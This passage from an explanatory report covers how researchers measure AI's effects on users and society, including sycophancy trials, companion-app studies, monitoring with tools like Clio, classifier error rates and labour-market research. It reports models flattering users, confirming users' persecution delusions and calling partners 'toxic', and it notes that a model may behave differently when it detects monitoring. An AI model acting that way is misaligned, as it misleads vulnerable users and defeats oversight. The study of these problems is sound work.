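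People who used the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral version. They spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that feeling easily understood by the AI raised the standard by which participants judged their friends and family. The analysis supports this only indirectly, because the team did not separately randomise how understood people felt.

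The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, not a main one. Their three main before-and-after outcomes were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above the average person, and none differed significantly between flattering and neutral AI. The team measured satisfaction weekly, but the no-AI group completed only the first and last surveys, so it can't serve as a comparison for satisfaction. The conversation topics also made it more likely that a difference would appear, because they centred on questionable decisions where agreement might do damage.

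Letting users choose a style may not solve the problem. In another experiment by the same team, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

### Why heavy users may differ from the start

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. This doesn't show that chatbots cause loneliness, because people chose how long to talk and the same pattern could appear even if the chatbot had no effect.

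Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and half of them become heavy users of a chatbot, along with a tenth of everyone else. Then 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the other 820 people (12%). Heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot hasn't changed how lonely anyone is.

People who choose to chat more may differ from those who choose to chat less, a problem called self-selection. Fang and colleagues reduced it by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, but that cannot account for events during the study. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), Fang raised the question of whether loneliness leads to more chatbot use or the reverse. One way to answer it is to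 randomly assign people to chat for either five or thirty minutes a day, then compare the two groups as assigned, regardless of how long each person actually chatted.

Following people for a year may still not show whether AI use affects their wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them (37%) again after about a year. People who stayed more engaged had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with others in person statistically accounted for most of the link. But the follow-up survey measured all three at once, so unhappiness could equally have led people to withdraw and turn to the chatbot. The people who returned may also differ from those who did not.

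### Matching companion users with similar people

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland tried to deal with self-selection using public Reddit posts. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), a study for the CHI 2026 conference, they compared 1,984 people who wrote about "my Replika", a companion chatbot, with three other groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither.

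From each person's earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress, the team estimated the probability that they would be a Replika user, then compared people with similar probabilities. It also compared changes instead of levels, as Chen and Stratton did with firms. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

The "after" period began with a person's first post in a Replika community. If lonely-sounding posts rose from 2% to 4% among Replika users and from 2% to 3% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 1 percentage point. In the study, the estimated effects were 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points for loneliness and 0.61 to 1.39 for suicidal language, depending on the comparison group. Language about depression also increased relative to all three comparison groups. Results for anxiety and grief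 were less consistent.

The method removes differences between people that stay constant over time, such as a lifelong tendency to write gloomily. It cannot remove the effect of an event, such as a bereavement, that leads someone to try Replika and would make their posts sadder even without the chatbot. This is a serious weakness here, because Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that people interviewed for the study often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown.

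The change in the posts may also overstate the change in the people who wrote them, because someone who joins a forum where members discuss loneliness will probably write about it more. The results are a good reason to run a trial with companion users, but they are weak evidence of how much harm the product causes. Yuan and colleagues consider randomising companion use neither practical nor ethical. Their view is persuasive for people in crisis, but Kirk's trial shows that researchers can safely randomise at least some features of a companion among ordinary adults.

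### What happens when a companion disappears

Users do not choose when an outage or forced update happens, so studying its effects avoids part of the self-selection problem. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found spikes in negative posts in a Character.AI community on Reddit during service outages, with some users describing symptoms of withdrawal. Given the timing, the outages probably caused the posts. But people complain when any popular service fails, and those who post may be the most attached, so the spikes cannot show how common dependence is.

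Comparing how people react to losing a companion and to losing other products helps to separate a sense of loss from annoyance. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) examined posts before and after Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), that change provoked more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health than OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. When researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing various things, the users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a beloved pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests that their answers reflect attachment and not just irritation at a worse product.

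A single disruption can coincide with other news, so *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) applies the before-and-after comparison to 30 disruptions on several platforms. The method still measures the distress of losing a companion, which people can feel even if the companion was good for them. A trial that includes a group who never had a companion could test whether people are better off without one.

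## Monitoring use and harm after release

Most trials reach a few thousand people, all of whom have agreed to take part. A developer's records cover everyone who uses its product, including people in crisis whom researchers could not ethically assign to a chatbot. If a harm affects one user in a thousand, a trial of 2,000 people will include about two cases, while the records of a service with a hundred million users will contain about 100,000, though these are difficult to find.

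The work has six steps:

1. Decide what to watch for, and define it closely enough that two people would label the same conversation in the same way.
2. Collect signals, such as conversation logs, user ratings, complaints, incident reports and field studies.
3. Classify them, usually with another language model, because there are far too many for people to read.
4. Estimate how common the harm is, allowing for the classifier's mistakes.
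5. Investigate whether the flagged cases are real and what caused them.
6. Act, for example by retraining the model, banning an account or withdrawing a release, and then measure again.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. The update had passed OpenAI's pre-release checks, which did not include a specific test for flattery. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably made the problem worse.

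### Six things to monitor

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers to find out what people monitor and what obstacles they face. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) divides monitoring into six categories. The table gives one difficulty from the report for each category.

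| Category | Question | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to check against are often late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy |
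| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit to people are still undeveloped |

Effects on belief, attachment and wellbeing fall mainly under human factors. This category made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected it. Participants said that operators often do not know who their users are, although the stakes are different when those users are children or doctors. Logs record people's requests but seldom their reasons. Participants also wanted to know how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a system, which requires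 following the same users over time.

The main gap in monitoring large-scale impacts is deciding what to count. An incident log records individual events, but some harms are spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single case would stand out. Rao and colleagues also limited their work to AI systems and the components around them, leaving out wider economic and social trends. Even a company that monitored all six categories would therefore know little about effects on the labour market.

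### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, describe a process that runs as follows:

1. **Extract facts.** Clio takes a sample of conversations and records attributes of each one, called facets. Ordinary code counts things like the number of messages. Claude answers questions such as what task the user wants done, with instructions to omit private information.
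2. **Group similar answers.** A model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of several central points, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
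4. **Describe the rest.** Claude reads sample conversations from each group and writes a title and summary, again with instructions to leave out private details.
5. **Check the descriptions.** Claude reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. **Arrange the results.** Clio sorts thousands of groups into broader categories, which staff can browse on a map or as a tree.

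If someone asks for help with a letter to a named landlord about damp, Claude might record the task as drafting a housing complaint. An analyst would see only a group of similar requests and how many it contains.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. They counted information as private if it could identify a person or a small organisation, such as a business with 15 staff. The layers do not provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which is hard to give for free text. To check accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

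Clio doesn't require anyone to specify a harm in advance, so it can reveal uses that Anthropic did not expect. It can also expose misuse that is not visible in any single conversation. For example, Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines.

The groups are much less reliable as a measure of how common a harm is. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists several reasons in its guidance to outside researchers on the tool, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. The summary instructions also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a correct answer given without hedging may end up in a group labelled "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. The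 published accuracy tests covered only conversation topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings.

Anthropic therefore recommends measuring prevalence with a classifier that has fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", and using the groups to understand what each category contains.

### Looking for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods in this way to study how often Claude might lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values. The paper calls this situational disempowerment.

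The team took 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of potential disempowerment. The rates in the table are shares of the full sample and come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

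| Potential for | What counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The model confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the model | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates were higher in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated as having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as were about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The average over all conversations would therefore fall if software development became a larger share of use, even if the rate for personal conversations stayed the same.

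Reality distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing with users, and seldom from it inventing facts. In one group of severe cases, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" as their accounts grew more elaborate. Value judgement distortion often involved Claude declaring a partner "toxic" or "manipulative". The most common form of action distortion was Claude writing a complete script for a personal message, which the user appeared to send as written. In all three types, users usually asked for these responses and rarely objected to them.

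### How users rated these conversations

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it were more likely to be rated thumbs up than the average conversation.

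Users gave below-average ratings when they appeared to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgements against their own values, and they often showed signs of regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A company that relies on ratings to find problems could miss these cases.

The results do not prove that people prefer disempowering replies. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training as a stand-in for human judgement. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, selecting the replies that the model scored highest did not much change how often such replies occurred. Training with a preference model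 may therefore not create the problem, but developers cannot rely on it to fix the problem.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rate also rose within the personal topics, so a change in the mix of topics does not explain the increase. However, the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models improve, users have fewer simple failures to report, so emotional conversations may make up more of the sample even if they have not become more common overall.

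### Why potential is not observed harm

Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for disempowerment to a patient's dependence on a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so harm is possible, but whether it happens depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest. Similarly, a user who asks Claude to write a message to an estranged brother may send something that misrepresents their feelings, or may finally say what they have meant for years. The transcript would look much the same in either case because it does not record the user's values.

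The team also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user reporting that they had sent a message and regretted it. It found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, for action distortion in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, since most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to return and tell it. That is plausible for regret, but the figures could also be too high if the classifier mistook jokes or stories for reports of real life. The team had only a handful of confirmed examples to test it on.

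Neither figure measures what Claude caused. A user with a persecution delusion may have had it before the first message and might have found support for it elsewhere. To estimate the effect of the model's agreement, researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar users who by chance got a version that challenged them more.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI has published estimates for more specific dangers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these shares for October 2025.

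| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two shares correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. Some people are in both groups. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million in February and announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. If the October shares still applied, the two groups would have grown to about 630,000 and 1.35 million by then.

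The figures describe ChatGPT's users but do not measure its effect on them. In any large population, some people are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them will talk to a chatbot. To tell whether the rate among users is unusual, researchers would need the rate among similar non-users, measured in the same way.

Rates also depend on whether they are calculated per message, per conversation or per user. One person in a crisis may send two messages about it and two hundred about other things, so the share of messages about crises can be much smaller than the share of users in crisis. Anthropic's 1 in 1,300 is a share of conversations, so comparing it with OpenAI's 0.07% of users would not show which product is safer, even if the two companies were measuring the same problem.

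OpenAI used its monitoring to check whether a new version of GPT-5 handled these conversations better. It estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines had become 65% to 80% less common, depending on the subject. The estimate doesn't measure whether users fared better afterwards. It also relies on judgements of which replies are acceptable, and clinicians who rated the same replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

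### Why most alarms for a rare harm are false

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Even when both are high, most of the cases it flags may be harmless if the harm is rare.

Suppose that 1 in 1,300 conversations is a true case, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 1.3 million conversations, the results would be:

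| | True cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 12,990 | 13,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 1,286,010 | 1,286,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,299,000 | 1,300,000 |

The share of flagged conversations that are true cases, called the precision, is 900 / 13,890, or about 6%. The general formula, where p is the prevalence, is:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

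A company that automatically banned every flagged user, or sent each one a crisis message, would be wrong about 14 times for every time it was right. Specificity would have to be about 99.93% for half the flags to be correct.

Counting flags would also badly overstate the problem. The classifier flags 1.07% of conversations, nearly 14 times the true rate. If researchers know how often it errs, they can correct for this:

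true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.01068 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or about 1 in 1,300. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity is really 98.9% and the researchers believe it is 99%, their estimate will be about 1 in 530, which is more than twice as high.

A second check on the flagged conversations can remove most of the false positives. If another classifier with the same accuracy reviewed all 13,890 and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would keep 810 true cases and about 130 false ones, a precision of 86%. Two prompts to the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

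Missed cases are harder to find. The 100 in the example are among nearly 1.3 million conversations, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would probably find at most one. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept false alarms to catch a useful share of real emergencies.

The disempowerment study has the same problem. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's ratings with a human's for 50 conversations, on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The second figure counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one, although the headline rate depends on telling them apart. The 50 conversations also included extra severe cases, so they cannot show how often the classifier raises a false alarm in ordinary traffic.

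Opus rated 110,233 conversations and gave about 1,140 of them a severe rating for reality distortion. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 1,100 such ratings, so false alarms could account for nearly the whole figure, and a check on 50 conversations cannot rule that out. The first filter also removed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe, which would make the count too low. The published confidence intervals cover only sampling variation, not these errors. Sharma and colleagues say that their method does not give precise rates, so 1 in 1,300 is best read as an order of magnitude.

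### Incident reports

Incident reports can record harms that happen outside the conversation, because a relative, doctor, journalist or court may learn what happened afterwards. Rao and colleagues list three public collections: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker.

Incident databases each use their own criteria, and the field has no settled definition of an AI incident, so their totals cannot be directly added or compared. Coverage also depends heavily on the news, which may run dozens of articles on a dramatic case involving a famous product but miss a hundred people who lose money on bad advice. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore reflect more harm, more users or more interest from reporters.

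Workshop participants said they did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, or what should happen after a report. Companies have little reason to volunteer information that could bring lawsuits or help competitors, though some laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

A report of harm is most useful for helping a company decide what to search for in its logs, because a single well-documented case can show that a harm is possible and how it came about. It cannot show how often the harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many people used the system without trouble.

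### Field testing

In a field test, researchers watch people use a system where they would normally use it, or in similar conditions. They can ask what a user meant, see whether a nurse follows the advice on the screen, and return a month later. Field tests can fill many of the gaps in logs, but they cover far fewer people.

NIST launched the ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) in 2024 with three levels of testing: tests of the model, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system misbehave) and field testing. The field does not yet have a common method for field testing, which would let researchers compare what a model does in a laboratory with what happens when ordinary people use it. At the 2025 workshops, practitioners were still asking for guidance on how to run field studies.

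Slow approval is another obstacle. One participant described waiting months for permission to start studies that were formally exempt from the rules on research with human subjects, and a model can be replaced in that time. Organisations could shorten the delay by agreeing on a standard protocol in advance and changing only the model and the task for each study, although a study of people in distress would still need its own review.

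### Who gets to study the data

Companies hold nearly all the records of how people use their models and choose what to publish. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, the Stanford researcher whose team counted social impact evaluations: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations to provide such a source.

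The best-known public alternative is WildChat, a dataset that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built by offering free chatbots to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the extended version holds 4.8 million conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. Outsiders can read the text and check any classifier against it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent company reports on usage do not mention erotic or pornographic content, which researchers can study in WildChat.

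WildChat's users knew that strangers might read their conversations, so the dataset is a poor guide to what people confide in private. It also leans towards casual and creative use, and one released version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which are especially important for studying harm.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes studies of Anthropic's usage data designed by three outside teams: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, for a total of about 750,000. Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers and gave the researchers only the resulting groups and counts.

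The first findings were about ordinary use. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford team found that warmth from Claude correlated with positive feelings in users, though either could have prompted the other. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

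The contracts let Anthropic review the work for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and details that would help people break its rules, but did not let it block unwelcome conclusions. Before handing over the data, Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly to hide how users had got around safeguards, and told the researchers why. It has since published the data they received. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from it and failed, but did link one group to a well-known open-source project.

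The researchers had more independence than a company report offers, but they still relied on Anthropic at every stage. Anthropic chose research teams it already knew, paid for the analysis and operated the tool. Nobody outside Anthropic could read a conversation to check whether Claude had described it fairly. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading groups of conversations when applied to Claude's own traffic. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions from the results because its wording had probably misled the model.

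One remedy would be to let a few vetted outsiders read a random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to it, and measure the classifier's errors directly. Those users would lose some privacy, but it would test the classification step, which every published rate depends on. Even the closest access so far does not allow this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, from October 2026, reports that six METR staff can use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, but cannot see customer data.

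### What logs cannot show

Chat logs do not show what users do after a conversation, such as whether they sent a message they had drafted, saw a doctor or slept better. A user who never comes back may have recovered or come to serious harm. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not detect dependence that built up over months of short, unremarkable exchanges. They recommend user interviews, analysis across several sessions and randomised trials. With consent, a company could also send the same users a short wellbeing survey every few months and link the answers to their logs.

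People also use more than one product. Some users in the disempowerment study cited answers from other companies' chatbots as proof of their special cosmic role, so each company had records of only some of the relevant conversations. Employees with an approved assistant may still put some questions to a personal account that their employer cannot monitor. The studies of Claude's consumer traffic also leave out business customers and the apps that other firms build on the model. Many users could be attached to a companion app built this way without affecting Anthropic's published rates.

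People can run open-weight models on their own computers, so there may be no central log of their use. This also makes the figures from services that do keep logs harder to interpret. If a company bans people who seek help with fraud and some of them move to an open model, the company will record less misuse, but there may be just as much fraud as before.

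## Estimating effects on whole societies

AI can affect people who never use it, and most trials and chat logs don't capture this. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and a researcher gives a random half of them a model that improves their applications. The people with the model get seven of the jobs and the others get three, so their success rates are 14% and 6%. If the researcher then gives all 100 the model, there are still only ten jobs, and everyone's chance is 10%, the same as before the trial.

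The 8-point gain correctly measures how much the model helps an applicant when half of the competitors lack it, but not what happens when everyone has it. Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that one person's treatment changes another person's result. It differs from contamination because the control applicants lost jobs without using AI themselves.

Markets and institutions also adjust. If a model lets a translator handle twice as much text, prices may fall, customers may order more translations, and universities may train fewer translators. These changes take years and affect translators whether or not they use the model. Suppose chatbots lower everyone's pay in an occupation by 3% but raise users' pay by 1%. Users' pay then falls by about 2% and non-users' by 3%, so comparing the two groups shows a gain of about 1 point. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters,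 Rapid Currents*, call the shared effect that cancels out of such a comparison the "missing intercept".

People and firms that AI has not reached are also getting harder to find. In an official survey of Danish firms, 15% used AI in 2023 and 43% in 2025. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, argue that firms still without AI in 2025 are no longer a credible comparison group. But employment changes slowly, so only firms that adopted AI years ago have had time to show an effect. Researchers therefore need to record who is using AI long before the effects appear.

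### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to work alone, to have the option of asking GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, or to have the option of asking for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI. The table shows the differences from writers who worked alone.

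| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, as rated by readers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, as rated by readers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the same group | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" covered how well a story suited young readers and how likely it was to become a published book. Writers who scored lowest on a creativity word test beforehand gained most, while the highest scorers hardly gained at all. When the lowest scorers could get up to five ideas, readers rated their stories as up to 26.6% better written.

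To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding and compared it with the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale that goes up to 100. The increase was less than one point, which is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI. The stories written with AI were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed near their starting point.

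Variety is a property of the whole collection of stories, so neither rating one story at a time nor averaging the gains of individual writers could have revealed its loss. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved individual play while players converged on similar openings.

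The experiment cannot show how large the loss would be across a whole book market, because all the writers got their ideas from the same model and none of them had to sell a story. Editors who grew tired of similar plots might pay more for unusual ones. However, the analysis of incentives in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) suggests that people may keep producing similar work even when they know it harms the group as a whole.

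The loss of variety may also depend on how companies set up their products. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with 300 plots written by ten AI characters. It concluded that the loss may come from giving everyone the same AI, and that designers can avoid it.

### Randomising whole groups

Researchers can capture much of the interference between people by assigning whole schools, firms or towns to a treatment, so that people who influence one another are in the same arm. This assumes that the groups have little effect on each other.

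*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) randomised mathematics classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand pupils in total. Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Randomising whole classes kept pupils from sharing the chatbot's answers with control pupils in the same room, but friends in different classes could still share them.

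The price of this method is a loss of precision. Pupils at the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so each extra pupil adds less information than a pupil from somewhere new. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that lies between schools. With k schools of m pupils each, the trial carries about as much information as this number of independent pupils:

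effective number = (k × m) / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

For 50 schools of 100 pupils and a correlation of 0.05, that gives:

5,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) = 5,000 / 5.95 ≈ 840

Testing twice as many pupils at each school would raise the effective number only to about 913. With 50 schools, the effective number can never exceed 50 / 0.05, or 1,000, however many pupils are tested at each. Spreading the original 5,000 pupils over 100 schools would raise it to about 1,449.

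The limit is more serious for studies of towns. A trial of 20 towns with the same correlation could not provide more information than a trial of 400 independent people, however many residents took part. Residents also commute, and firms sell to customers elsewhere, so effects would spread from one town to another.

Researchers can measure interference by also varying the share of people who get access. They might give the model to nobody in some schools, half the pupils in others and everyone in the rest. They could then compare pupils without the model in the half-access schools with pupils in the no-access schools to see how people are affected when others around them use AI. In the ten-jobs example, a similar comparison would have shown non-users' chances falling from 10% to 6%.

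### Roll-outs, bans and outages

Companies often release a product in stages because they cannot supply everyone at once. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers underuse these roll-outs, which would cost little to study if companies coordinated them with academics. Comparing early and late groups is fair if the order depended on something like server capacity, but not if the company started with the people it expected to benefit most.

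*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents during the staggered roll-out of an AI assistant. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Such a comparison ends when the last group gets the product, so it usually cannot show effects that take years to appear. The study also could not show whether the firm's competitors lost customers.

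A ban takes a product away from people who already use it. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records of more than 8,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions.

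The comparison assumes that nothing else affected Italian programmers differently during those days. It measures the disruption of suddenly losing ChatGPT, including time spent trying to regain access, so it does not reliably show how productive they would have been if ChatGPT had never existed. Outages have the same weakness and are usually even shorter, so they are more useful for studying habits and dependence than jobs or schooling.

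### Surveys and simulations

Repeated surveys, in which representative samples answer the same questions every year, can show how fast a society is changing. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, dropped its questions on AI in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them, which is why Bonin and colleagues could identify firms that first used AI in 2023.

Surveys are less good at showing what caused a change. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), about 90% of firms said that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. To answer, a manager has to guess how many people the firm would have hired without AI. Small changes across many firms could go unnoticed.

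Researchers can use simulation to try out conditions that do not yet exist. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) varied the AI agents, tasks and groups of users to build models that predict how the diversity of creative work changes. Earlier studies had mostly shown that AI can reduce this diversity in a few fixed set-ups.

A simulation's results depend on its assumptions about how people respond. Replacing the people with language models would be especially risky here because *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* found that current models do not reproduce the variety of human groups. A simulated society of copies of one model might look uniform even before its members used AI.

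### Young workers in the United States

Researchers cannot randomly assign AI to occupations, but they can compare occupations whose tasks a language model could speed up with occupations whose tasks it could not. As in Chen and Stratton's study of firms, the comparison assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

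1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, without dismissing more of them.

The study's headline figure has risen with each version, partly because the measure changed. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and the November 2025 version reported 16%. Both figures were adjusted for events at individual firms, but the latest figure, 19%, is not. By the simpler measure now in use, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened more slowly than the three headline figures suggest.

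Critics have proposed other causes, including the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, which might have hurt the same occupations. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) replied that interest rates do not explain well why young workers in particular were affected. In the August 2026 analysis, employment among young workers fell by 17.9 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 points after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates. The measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and reflects mainly industries that make goods, so it may not fully capture how the 2022 rises affected office work.

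Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes more difference, halving the estimate to about 9 points. The larger figure is too high if graduates had problems unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the smaller figure is too low.

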